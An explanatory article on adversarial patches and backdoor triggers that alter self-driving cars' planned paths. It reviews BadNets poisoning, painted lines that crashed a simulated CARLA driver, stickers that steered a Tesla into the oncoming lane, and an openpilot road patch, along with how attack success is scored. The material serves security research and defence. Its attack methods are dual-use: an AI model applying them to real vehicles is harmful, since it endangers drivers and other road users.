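# Visual triggers and patches that change a self-driving car's planned path

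## How a camera image becomes a driving plan, and how a trigger differs from a patch

A self-driving car plans its path for the next few seconds many times a second, then steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. Neural networks now do part or all of this work, which they learn from examples, mostly recordings of people driving. These networks have a weakness that researchers first studied in programs that label photographs. A small, deliberately designed pattern in the image can completely change the network's output, while a person looking at the same scene notices nothing important.

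An attacker can get this effect in two ways. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute image changes that make a correctly trained model give a wrong answer. In 2017 another group showed, with an attack called BadNets, that someone who can alter the training images can teach a network to give a wrong answer whenever a chosen mark appears. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on learned systems, describes both discoveries. On the road the two attacks can look identical, since in both the car plans a different path when a mark or object is in the scene. But they require different kinds of access, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

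### From image to wheels

The older way to build a self-driving car is the modular system, a chain of separately engineered parts. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual order. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. A perception module then finds and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates the position and speed of everything that moves. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses all of this to produce a trajectory, which the controller turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

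*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path planning, which finds a route to the destination, behaviour planning, which picks a manoeuvre, and motion planning, which works out a safe, comfortable and physically possible trajectory for that manoeuvre. The result is a list of waypoints, which are future positions with times attached. For a car driving straight ahead at 15 metres per second, the waypoints would be 7.5 m ahead after half a second, 15 m after one second, and so on. The route normally comes from the map and the chosen destination, so a pattern beside the road has little effect on it, but the pattern can change the manoeuvre or the waypoints.

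An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one learned system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines the term by how engineers train the system, whatever its internal structure. All the parts learn together, with the final driving output as the goal. Some early models had little internal structure. PilotNet, from 2016, went straight from a front camera image to a steering command.

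The image enters such a model as a grid of pixel values. The first layers convert it into features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures and, after more layers, to things like lane borders or vehicles. The model learns these features during training. Many models then project the features from several cameras onto a single grid that represents the road from above. The last component, the planning head, combines the features with inputs such as the car's speed and a route command, and outputs waypoints for a controller to follow. Some models generate many candidate trajectories and score them, and some use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to choose the manoeuvre.

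Guan and colleagues report that trajectories have become the most common output in this research. One reason is that engineers can check whether a list of waypoints would cause a collision or leave the drivable area before the car acts on it, which is much harder with a steering angle alone.

Carmakers have also moved toward end-to-end systems. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole stack, from camera input to actuation, with a single neural network, and Rivian and Mercedes-Benz (the latter with NVIDIA) have announced end-to-end systems too. The distinction between end-to-end and modular designs is blurry, though, because an end-to-end model can contain explicit lane maps or object lists, and the modules of a modular system usually contain neural networks.

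The system's design affects how an attack changes the car's path. In a modular system, a pattern typically corrupts one output, such as the list of detected objects, and that error must still get through tracking, planning and control before it affects the steering. In an end-to-end model, the features feed the plan directly, so a pattern may bend the trajectory without producing any intermediate output that an engineer could identify as the mistake. Guan and colleagues note more generally that when a jointly trained model fails, it can be harder to find out which part was responsible.

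### What two degrees does

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) down the middle of a straight lane, and its planner produces a trajectory that points 2 degrees to one side. After *t* seconds the car's distance from the centre line is

*y* = *v* · *t* · sin θ

At *v* = 15 m/s, a car heading 2° off course drifts sideways at *v* sin 2° ≈ 15 × 0.035 ≈ 0.53 m/s, or about 2.1 m after four seconds. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.9 m, which leaves (3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 m on each side, so the car reaches the edge of the lane in about 1.5 seconds. On a plot of the planned path, the waypoint one second ahead would be only about half a metre out of place.

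This assumes that the car follows the bad plan all the way, but normally the planner replaces it first. If a planner makes ten plans a second and only one is wrong, the car moves about 5 cm sideways before the next plan corrects it. To push a car out of its lane, a pattern therefore has to work in many consecutive images as the distance and viewing angle change. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) studies printed posters that make an object detector report vehicles that aren't there. It makes a similar point, that a driving system is likely to treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise.

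But once the car has drifted, its camera captures views that are rare in recordings of good driving, and a model trained on such recordings may do worse on them. Errors can then compound even without further influence from the pattern.

### Why a network reacts to things a driver ignores

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the examples, and the network can use any regularity in the images that helps. People use some of these regularities too, such as lane lines or brake lights. Others are textures and faint pixel statistics that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data but mean nothing to a person. Vassilev and colleagues give reliance on these "non-robust features" as a possible explanation for why adversarial patterns can change a network's output, though the theory is not settled. If it is correct, a pattern in which such a feature is strong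 can change the output even though a driver would ignore it.

Guan and colleagues describe planners that rely heavily on the car's current motion and too little on the camera images, because recent motion already predicts the recorded path quite well. This is a shortcut rather than an attack, but both arise because the training objective rewards whatever predicts the recording.

Then there is simple addition. For small changes, the shift in a network's output is approximately

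Δ*y* ≈ Σ *gᵢ* · *δᵢ*

where *δᵢ* is the change to pixel *i* and *gᵢ* is the sensitivity of the output to that pixel. An image has a great many pixels. If every change pushes the output in the same direction, changes that are each too faint to see can add up to a large shift. That is how a perturbation works, a faint change across most or all of the frame. A patch covers only a small region but changes the pixels there a lot, and for changes that large the formula is no more than a rough guide. Dirt, shadows and ordinary posters alter plenty of pixels too, but their contributions mostly cancel.

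A comparison in the poster study fits this account. One of the detectors it tested reported a phantom vehicle in 1.5% of attempts with no poster, 8.0% with a poster of random pixels, 30.4% with a photograph of a real vehicle, and 62.6% with the computed poster.

A response planted in training doesn't depend on such a quirk. In BadNets, the attackers added a small mark to some of the training images and changed those images' labels, and the network learned to associate the mark with the new label, just as it learned everything else. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without extra assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a planted feature from the features that occur naturally in the data. A tampered model can pass its ordinary tests because the attacker picks a rare trigger, and the model performs normally as long as the test images don't contain it.

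### Tampered model or clean model

A trigger is a pattern, object or event that activates a response planted in the model during training. The planted link between the trigger and the harmful output is a backdoor, and the usual way to create one is poisoning, which means altering part of the training data. A patch is a visible, localised pattern computed to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. One way to tell them apart is to train the same kind of model on clean data and show it the pattern. A patch will often still mislead the model, but a trigger will have no special effect. Retraining on clean data therefore removes a backdoor but leaves the model as sensitive to patches as before.

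Triggers and patches require different things from an attacker. To plant a backdoor, the attacker must control the training code, some of the training data, or a model that the developer gets from a supplier. The trigger must then appear in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. The trigger can be an ordinary object, and later work has used traffic cones.

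An attacker can make a patch without access to training, but how they compute it depends on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its internal weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. Black-box attackers often compute the pattern on a substitute model and rely on it working on the target too. It frequently does, apparently because networks trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks robot arms rather than cars, makes a typical set of assumptions: the attacker knows the model completely or works from a substitute, may place a printed sheet in the scene, and can't change the user's instructions to the robot.

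White-box assumptions are the more common. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on camera-based perception in robots and vehicles, 20 of which assume white-box access. That assumption makes sense for finding out how badly a model can fail, but it is less informative about what a stranger at the roadside could do.

### Image file or road

Whether somebody tampered with the model is a separate question from where the pattern sits, though papers often conflate the two. A digital pattern exists only in the image data, so the attacker has to change the image after the camera produces it. One attack in the survey by Li and colleagues does this by intercepting the camera data before the operating system processes them. A physical pattern exists in the world and requires no access to the car's computers, but it has to keep working after printing and under changing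 light, distance and angle, and it can't adapt to each new frame.

An attack is much less effective when a single patch has to work in every frame. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a collision rate of 13.6% for such a patch, compared with 38.4% for digital changes to the images. Even this "physical" patch was only simulated in recorded driving data. This is common, so it is worth checking whether the patch in any given paper was ever printed.

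The two distinctions give four combinations.

| Combination | What the attacker needs | Defences that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, in the image file | A hand in training, plus access to the image data inside the car | Cleaning the training data; reconstructing the trigger; inspecting and repairing the model; securing the link from camera to computer |
| Trigger, in the world | A hand in training, plus a way to place the object or stage the event, or the patience to wait for it | The same training-stage defences; cross-checks with other sensors |
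| Perturbation or patch, in the image file | Access to the image data inside the car, plus the model's weights, its outputs or a substitute model | Adversarial training; randomised smoothing; formal verification; securing the link from camera to computer |
| Patch, in the world | A place within the camera's view, plus the model's weights, its outputs or a substitute model | Adversarial training that includes patches; cross-checks with other sensors; plausibility checks on the trajectory |

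The model-level defences in the table are the main classes that Vassilev and colleagues list, who cover the two kinds of attack in separate chapters. Adversarial training adds misleading images, with their correct answers, to the training set. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most likely answer. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no change within some limit can alter the output. The other entries in the table follow from where the pattern enters the system.

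None of these defences is complete, even for its own row of the table. Trigger reconstruction generally assumes a fixed visual pattern, so it suits a sticker much better than an event. Randomised smoothing guarantees protection only against changes up to a certain total size, and a patch that rewrites every pixel it covers can easily exceed that limit.

### Papers that say "trigger" and mean something else

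Published work does not always use "trigger" and "patch" this way. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* is about patches used against untampered detectors. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses "patch-based triggers" for true triggers that look like stickers. Even the NIST taxonomy uses the term "trigger object" in its chapter on attacks against clean models.

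*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) is the most confusing case because its patch can be switched on and off, yet the attack involves no backdoor. Many cameras use motion sensors to steady their images, and the right kind of sound can make those sensors register movement that never happened. The stabiliser compensates for the false movement, which blurs the image. The team computed a printed patch that misleads a normal, untampered model only when this particular blur is present. The patch is designed to do nothing without the sound, so most cars would pass it unaffected. *TPatch* uses "trigger" to mean the blur, which is a change to the camera image and not to the model.

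Zhu and colleagues set out to hide real objects from detectors, create false ones and make classifiers mislabel things. In outdoor tests with real vehicles, their best results over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding and 86.4% for creating. The targets were three object detectors and eight image classifiers, so these figures measure effects on recognition, not on planned paths. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, point out that the attacker needs a camera of the same model as the victim's, detailed knowledge of its sensors, and costly sound equipment close to the target. Their design replaces the sound with something visible, such as coloured light on the patch or an object beside it. They also call this a trigger, and the model is again clean.

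### How researchers score an attack

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of trials that produce the intended wrong output. Researchers choose what counts as the intended output in each study, and that choice can affect the rate more than the attack does. In the poster study by Wang and colleagues, the rate is 62.6% when success means that the detector places a phantom vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre. With a limit of 0.5 m, the rate for the same posters and detector is 23.3%.

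For trajectories there is a further complication, because planners make errors without any attack. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, deal with this by subtraction. They measure how far the output lies from the correct path with the disturbance and without it, and only the difference counts:

excess error = *d*(disturbed output, correct path) − *d*(normal output, correct path)

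Say a planner is normally 0.9 m off and the disturbance makes it 1.3 m off. The excess is 0.4 m, and the attack succeeds only if that is above the threshold set beforehand. A study that skipped the subtraction would credit the attacker with the full 1.3 m. (The disturbances in *ReasonBreak* are typing errors and similar corruptions in text instructions, but the scoring problem is the same for images.)

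The test method matters as much as the threshold. An open-loop test feeds recorded images to the model and scores its outputs, which have no effect on the car's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car, usually in a simulator, and the next image depends on the car's new position. Open-loop tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but they can't show whether a planner would have recovered from a mistake or made it worse. Closed-loop tests can, but they rely on a simulator that may not resemble real roads. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that runs the same driving models both ways, finds that open-loop results don't necessarily correspond to closed-loop results, even without an attacker.

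Teymoorianfard and colleagues define attack success rate differently for open-loop and closed-loop tests, so the two rates are not directly comparable. In open-loop tests, a case counts as a success if any one of several attempted disturbances works, which makes the rate an upper bound. In closed-loop tests, one random disturbance is applied per step, and the attack succeeds only if the excess error, averaged over a run of consecutive steps, exceeds the threshold.

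An attack can often fool a detector without changing what the car does, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They took published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors, printed the altered signs and measured from video how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then used those rates to simulate a car with a complete modular system, in which the detector was followed by a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame, a planner and a controller. The strongest attack had a 71.2% success rate against the detector alone, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

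The car stopped because the attacks worked well far from the sign but poorly close to it, and the tracker only needed to register the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 miles per hour that distance is about 15 m. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m away, which was enough for the tracker to register it in time.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware. Few attack studies go even as far as a simulator, and *AD²* (2026) describes closed-loop evaluation as still rare. The 0% is not very reassuring, because when Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole driving system, the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose by around 70%.

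## Black lines painted on a simulated road, 2019

Four years before those stop-sign simulations, a group based mainly at Washington University in St. Louis found that black lines drawn on a simulated road could send a car off its path. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues presented a first version of the work at a conference in 2019 and published the journal article, *Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models*, in 2020. They tested the lines in closed loop, letting a neural network drive over them in a simulator and recording where the car went. Most earlier studies of attacks had counted wrong labels on still images or on a fixed set of views. In this study, an attack counted only if the car left its lane, hit something or took the wrong turn.

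The group chose black lines because they look like skid marks or traces of roadworks and would confuse few human drivers. The lines count as a very plain patch, and the attack is black-box. The search put a candidate pattern on the road, ran the simulation, scored the drive and tried another. It needed a copy of the driving software and about a thousand test drives per scenario.

### The simulator and its two drivers

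The simulator was CARLA, an open-source model of urban driving that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built for training and testing self-driving systems. It came with two camera-based end-to-end models that output driving commands rather than waypoints, so the only trajectory to measure is the one the car drives.

The first model learned by imitating about 14 hours of human driving. The second learned by reinforcement, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. Its reward rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and any overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane. It trained for the equivalent of 12 days of non-stop driving but still drove much worse than the first. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that, on single-turn trips with no black lines on the road, the first model reached its destination 89% of the time in the town used for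 training, and the second 34%. In an unfamiliar town, the figures were 59% and 12%.

Boloor and colleagues therefore concentrated on the imitation-learned driver. They also used only stretches of road that the models could drive with minimal infractions when there were no black lines. Otherwise, many of the failures would have been unrelated to the lines.

The main scenarios were a straight road and 90-degree bends to the left and right. (The study calls the bends "turns", but they involve no junction.) In a first, coarse sweep of patterns, some lines made both drivers commit infractions, and pairs of lines caused more serious infractions than single lines. The reinforcement-learned driver was easier to mislead, but it drove badly even without the lines, so this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

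### Right bends were the most fragile

For the larger experiment, the group tried 400 random patterns in each scenario and then 600 more that an algorithm picked. The algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results so far to estimate which untried pattern is likely to score highest. The score that worked best compared the steering with and without the lines, frame by frame:

*S* = Σ | *θₜ*(with lines) − *θₜ*(without lines) |

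where *θₜ* is the steering command in frame *t*. These are the outcomes of the 600 guided runs with that score:

| Scenario | No infraction | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

The columns overlap because a car that crashes has usually crossed the opposite lane and left the road first. The runs on left bends had no collisions, but in nearly all of them the car entered the lane for oncoming traffic.

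The 95.2% figure is the share of runs that ended in a collision during a search for collisions and other failures, not the chance that a black line on a right-hand bend causes a crash. Once the search algorithm finds a pattern that works, it tries similar ones, and many of those work too. Random marks would succeed much less often. In the group's own comparison, successful patterns accumulated noticeably faster after the 400 random trials, when the guided search began.

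The collision rate depended on the score the search algorithm used. When the algorithm maximised the car's distance from its normal path instead, 24.0% of the runs on the right bend ended in a collision, compared with 9.5% when it used the plain sum of the steering commands. The driver, the bend and the number of runs were the same.

The plain sum works badly because the car corrects itself. If a pattern makes the car steer at +0.2 for ten frames and the car then steers back at −0.2 for ten frames, the plain sum is zero, while *S* is 4. On the straight road, a search guided by the plain sum caused infractions in only 1% of runs, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the car was robust.

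This ability to recover probably also explains part of why the straight road was hard to attack. The driver was deliberately trained to recover, using a method that Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) developed in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. They disturbed the steering during some recordings so that the network would learn from examples of people bringing a drifting car back into line. In their tests, leaving out those recordings cut the share of completed trips in the training town from 88% to 56%.

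A follow-up by members of the same group supports this ranking, which would otherwise rest on thin evidence from one stretch of road of each shape. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) attacked the imitation-learned driver in 40 scenarios with a faster, white-box search. They tested each finished pattern in ten drives among randomly placed cars and pedestrians and added up penalty points, such as 2 for a lane violation and 6 for hitting another vehicle. Because these scores measure finished patterns, they avoid the problem with counting runs inside a search. With a single black rectangle on the road, the average penalty was 2.33 on straight roads, 4.15 where the car had to go left and 6.90 where it had to go right.

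Yang and colleagues had computed the patterns for a clear noon, and the penalties were lower under cloud, in rain and at sunset. The overall average for the single black rectangle fell from 4.25 to between 3.14 and 3.56, so much of the effect remained. Both studies used the same simulator and driver, so the ranking may not hold for other simulators or drivers.

### Sending the car down another road

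Boloor and colleagues also tried what they call hijacking, in which the lines make the car take a route the attacker chose. They first recorded how the car steered when given the command for that route, such as "turn right". Then they restored the original command and searched for lines that would reproduce that steering. A run counted as a success only if the car took the new route without any infraction or collision.

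The tests took place at a three-way junction because CARLA's maps had no crossroads at the time. Each of the three approaches has two ways out, which gives six possible redirections.

| Route command | Attacker's route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0% |

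Boloor and colleagues don't say how many runs each percentage is based on, so small differences in this table may mean nothing. Like the collision figures, these rates come from a search, so they don't measure everyday risk.

Redirecting a car is harder than crashing it, mainly because a car can crash in many ways. A brief error at the wrong moment can be enough, almost regardless of which way the car goes. A hijack succeeds only if the car begins the wrong manoeuvre, follows it all the way round and finishes in the correct lane. The group found lines that caused infractions in all six cases, including the one where no hijack succeeded.

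The design of the network probably makes hijacking harder still. The network has shared layers that process the image and the car's speed, followed by a separate branch for each route command. Codevilla and colleagues write this as

output = *Aᶜ*( *J*(image, speed) )

where *J* stands for the shared layers and *Aᶜ* for the branch that belongs to command *c*. Lines on the road change the image and therefore the result of *J*, but they can't change *c*. If the command is "right", the steering comes from a branch that learned only from right turns, and the attacker has to get a left turn out of it. This would explain why hijacks were rare, although Boloor and colleagues did not test it, for instance by attacking a similar network without branches.

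The two highest rates are for cars that should have turned but went straight, which requires the lines only to suppress a turn. The two lowest are for left turns. The article doesn't discuss this pattern, but left turns may have lower rates because in right-hand traffic they are longer and cross the opposite lane, which leaves more opportunity for an infraction. The low rates contrast oddly with the crash tests, in which a car on a right-hand bend veered left very readily, so it is evidently much easier to push a car to the left than to get it to complete a left turn.

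### Lines that may have looked like a kerb

To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues analyzed the right bend using deconvolution, a technique that traces strong activity inside a network back to the parts of the image that produced it. They mapped the 200 strongest responses in the fifth of the network's eight image-processing layers onto the camera picture.

They compared three images. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right).

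- On the right bend without lines, the strongest responses followed the double yellow line in the middle of the road, and the network steered right, at +0.58.
- On the same bend with a successful pair of lines, the responses came mostly from the painted lines. The network steered left, at −0.18.
- On an ordinary left bend without lines, the kerb produced the strongest responses, and the steering was −0.24.

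The second and third maps looked alike, and the steering was similar. The group concluded that the lines reproduce the network activity that an entirely different scene would cause. On this account, the network responds to the lines partly as if they were the kerb on a left-hand bend, and steers left to avoid it.

The idea is plausible and fits the direction in which the car swerved, but the evidence is only one image per case. Boloor and colleagues first write "we speculate", then say that the left-bend image confirms the speculation, which is too strong. They argue that one image is enough because the network's output depends only on the current image. This rules out any influence from earlier frames, but it doesn't show that other successful patterns work the same way, or that unsuccessful ones fail to produce the same activity.

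A map of strong responses shows where in the image they came from, but it doesn't directly show how the network interpreted the lines. The strongest responses also may not be the ones that set the steering. Perhaps the lines mattered because they drew activity away from the yellow line, and any other conspicuous shape would have done the same. Separating these explanations would require suppressing the kerb-like activity inside the network and checking whether the car turned right again. The study didn't do this, so the kerb explanation is best treated as a good hypothesis about one attack.

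### An old simulator and a driver on its own

All of these experiments ran in version 0.8.2 of the CARLA simulator. The group describes the lines as physically realisable, meaning that somebody could paint them, but did not try them on a real road. Work on stickers and printed patches against the lane-keeping systems of production cars did include real-road tests.

The driver was also simple by later standards. It worked from a single image of 200 by 88 pixels, less than a fiftieth of what an ordinary high-definition camera records, and at that resolution a dark line may look much like the edge of a kerb. It had no lidar or radar to detect that the "kerb" was flat, and no separate safety component checked its commands before they reached the wheels. Boloor and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need changes to work on full driving systems that combine several sensors, such as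 Baidu's Apollo.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues make a related criticism of this study and others that used a model from the CARLA 0.8 era. More recent CARLA drivers surround the network with controllers and GPS-based rules, and in later tests on complete agents these sometimes overrode errors that an attack had caused in the network. The 2019 results therefore show only that a few plain lines could be enough to change a car's path when a camera-only network controls it directly.

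## Stickers and printed road patches against production lane keeping

In March 2019, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent reported that a few small stickers on a real road had made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. Two longer academic studies followed, one on the same Tesla software and one on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many cars. These three reports describe the best-known attacks on lane keeping in production systems. They tested software from 2018 and 2019, and both systems now work quite differently.

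### From lane lines to steering

Lane keeping assist was in 1.4% of new US cars in model year 2015 and 86.3% in model year 2023, according to figures cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Simple versions only nudge the car back when it drifts towards a line. The attacks in this section target lane centering, which steers continuously while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

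Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the usual design. A neural network finds points along the lane lines in the front camera's image, and a fitting step draws a smooth curve through them. The desired path normally runs midway between the two curves:

path(*d*) = ½ · [ left(*d*) + right(*d*) ]

where *d* is the distance ahead and each term is a sideways position. A controller then works out the steering that follows this path as closely as the car's physical limits allow.

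If the network places the left line 1 m too far to the left at some point ahead, the path there moves 0.5 m to the left. If both lines shift by 1 m in the same direction, so does the path. This basic design has no later step that compares the lines with other evidence about where the road goes, so the error stays in the path.

An engineer can see this mistake by plotting the detected lines, which was not possible with the end-to-end driving model that swerved at black lines.

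### The Tesla that followed stickers across a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S running Autopilot software 2018.6.1. The team had hacked its own car's Autopilot computer, so it could feed altered images to the lane detector and read the results. An attacker would need that access to develop a pattern, but would not need to hack the victim's car.

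The team first tried to hide a real lane line from the detector. Heavy digital noise over the line worked, but lighter noise had almost no effect. Markings on a real road also removed the line from the car's display, but the team thought a driver would be sure to notice them. The team concluded that the detector was robust against this kind of attack and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

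The detector's ability to complete a worn line from a few fragments suggested the opposite attack, which was to make it build a false line from unrelated fragments. Three tiny squares in a camera image made it detect a false line with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lines stop, and let the car cross with Autosteer on. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. Partway across, it mistook the centre line of the road beyond for its right-hand edge and ended up on the wrong side.

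The crossing is the only lane test in which the white paper describes the car steering itself. The paper does not give the car's speed or the number of attempts.

Tesla replied that the sticker attack is "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tencent Keen Security Lab published this reply with its findings. The Register (2019) reported that Elon Musk had praised the work and that Tesla had seemingly patched the flaws. But Tesla mentioned no fix for the stickers in its reply. The fixes it described were for a separate finding, in which the team hacked the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a gamepad.

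The fuller academic account came from Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a collaboration between Keen Lab and two universities. They used the same Tesla model and software version. Their method was black-box, in that they never recovered the network's weights, but they could still read the lane detector's output for any image they chose. An automated search looked for marks that a person would barely notice and that nevertheless produced a strong false line. (They call the marks perturbations, but in the terms used here they are a patch.)

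The study moved from image files to the road in three steps:

- In the digital tests, the search found a working pattern for all five camera images the group tried, none of which originally produced a lane line on the attacked side. Clean, uncluttered ground was the easiest to attack. The score, which rewards a strong false line and a faint pattern, ranged from 579 on such ground to 108 on a dirty corner.
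- In the first road test, the group drove towards real stickers and recorded 60 frames of the detector's output. The false line appeared in both bright and dark conditions.
- In the last test, the car crossed an intersection under Autosteer at just over 40 km/h, with nobody touching the controls. It moved 5.1 m sideways and continued in the oncoming lane.

The third step is strong evidence that the false line reached the steering, but it is a demonstration, so it provides no success rate.

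Jing and colleagues also argue that a driver could not have intervened. They put the time for the 5.1 m deviation at 0.918 seconds, against 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for a driver to react to something unexpected. That can't be right for the whole swerve. A car that starts out driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least

*a* = 2 · 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12 m/s²

which is more than 1 g and beyond what ordinary road tyres can deliver. The figure matches a car that travels at 40 km/h and points 30 degrees to the left from the first instant, so it looks like a calculation and not a measurement. The real swerve must have taken longer, and an attentive driver may well have had time to stop it.

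Tesla confirmed to the group that the attack could change the car's behaviour under Autosteer. It again stressed that drivers must pay full attention and did not mention any plan for a fix.

### A patch that looks like a road repair

The Tesla attack worked where the road had no lane lines. Sato and colleagues tested whether a pattern could also move a car out of a properly marked lane, where people normally use lane centering. They chose openpilot because it was the only production system with public code, and they assumed a white-box attacker. Most tests used version 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

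Their pattern imitates a dirty repair patch in the road surface. Repairs and dirt are common, so they give a driver little reason to take over. The group also kept the real lane lines visible on the patch. A person sees a marked lane with some dirt in it, while the network outputs lane lines that bend to one side.

Because openpilot limits how fast the steering can turn, fooling it on a single frame could move the car at most 0.3 mm sideways at 45 mph before the next frame arrived. The patch therefore has to fool openpilot over successive frames, but once the car starts to move sideways, the camera sees the patch from positions that aren't in the original recording.

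The group dealt with this by simulating the car's motion alongside the recording. After each frame, a simple model of how a car moves took openpilot's steering command and calculated the new position and heading:

state(*t* + 1) = *M*( state(*t*), steering(*t*) )

The software then shifted and rotated the next recorded image to show roughly what the camera would have seen from there, and gave that image to openpilot. This falls between an open-loop and a closed-loop test, because the scenery comes from a recording but each of openpilot's outputs changes its next input.

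The full method, which accounted for the motion, succeeded in 100% of scenarios at the largest patch size, compared with 50% for a patch computed from a single frame. At the smallest size, the rates were 66% and 0%. Plain white lines drawn in the same area, a stronger version of the Tesla stickers, succeeded in 54% of scenarios at the largest size and 2.5% at the smallest. So openpilot was fairly resistant to small false lines on a marked road, which suggests that the intersection was important to the Tesla result.

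The main evaluation used 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. An attack succeeded if the side of the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, which required a drift of 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a narrower local road. The success rate was 97.5% for the faintest version of the patch and 100% for two more visible ones, and the average time to reach the line was about 0.9 seconds. At 65 mph, drifting 0.735 m in 0.9 seconds requires an average heading error of only about 1.6 degrees.

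The 2.5-second limit is the group's figure for how long an average driver takes to act after seeing a hazard, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers. By that figure, a driver who notices nothing until the car starts to drift will react too late to keep it in the lane. At 0.9 seconds the car has only touched the line, though, and whether it then hits anything depends on what is next to it.

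A driver who distrusts the patch has more time to react, so the researchers showed 100 people still images of the approach. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 15% said they would take over for the two fainter versions, about the same as for a clean repair patch. The survey excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, which makes sense for studying people who trust lane centering but means the percentages don't describe drivers in general.

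### No printed patch steered a moving car

The headline results of *Dirty Road Can Attack* include a real car that crashed into obstacles in every trial. It is easy to come away thinking that the car drove over a patch, but it didn't. The study combined four kinds of test:

| Test | Where the patch was | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 recorded scenarios | Added digitally to the images | A calculated position | Out of the lane in at least 97.5% |
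| Driving simulator | On the virtual road | A simulated car | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Model road at 1:12 scale | Printed on paper | Nothing; the camera stood on a tripod | Steering command of 24.5° left, against 0.9° right without the patch |
| 2019 Toyota Camry | Nowhere; false lane data went straight into the software | A real car at about 28 mph | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 trials, and in none of 10 without the false data |

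The model road test shows that a pattern can still mislead lane detection after being printed and filmed, and the Camry test shows that false lane data can steer a real car into an obstacle. Neither shows that a full-size patch can mislead lane detection in a moving car for long enough to do the same. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that they had no private test site and could not safely or legally put a patch on a public road.

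In the Camry trials, the lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. The car's automatic emergency braking did not engage either.

The group could not test whether the patch would fool other manufacturers' systems. Across three openpilot lane models with different designs, a patch made for one worked on another 63% of the time on average. The group also tried five ways of filtering the camera image as a defence, but whenever the filter was mild enough to leave normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

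### How much of this applies to cars on sale today

Both systems have probably dropped this specific mechanism. Tesla's version 12 replaced its stack with a single network. Comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, writes in its notes on *openpilot 0.11* that since 2021 it has shipped models that do not refer to lane lines at all. According to its notes on *openpilot 0.9.7*, the network now predicts the desired curvature of the car's path directly. The formula above no longer applies without a pair of detected lines to average.

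Newer systems without a separate lane detector may still be vulnerable to misleading road markings. A network that learns from human driving will learn that lines usually matter, and the simulated driver in the 2019 black-line experiments also had no separate lane detector. But the old success rates are very weak evidence of how often an attack on the current software would work.

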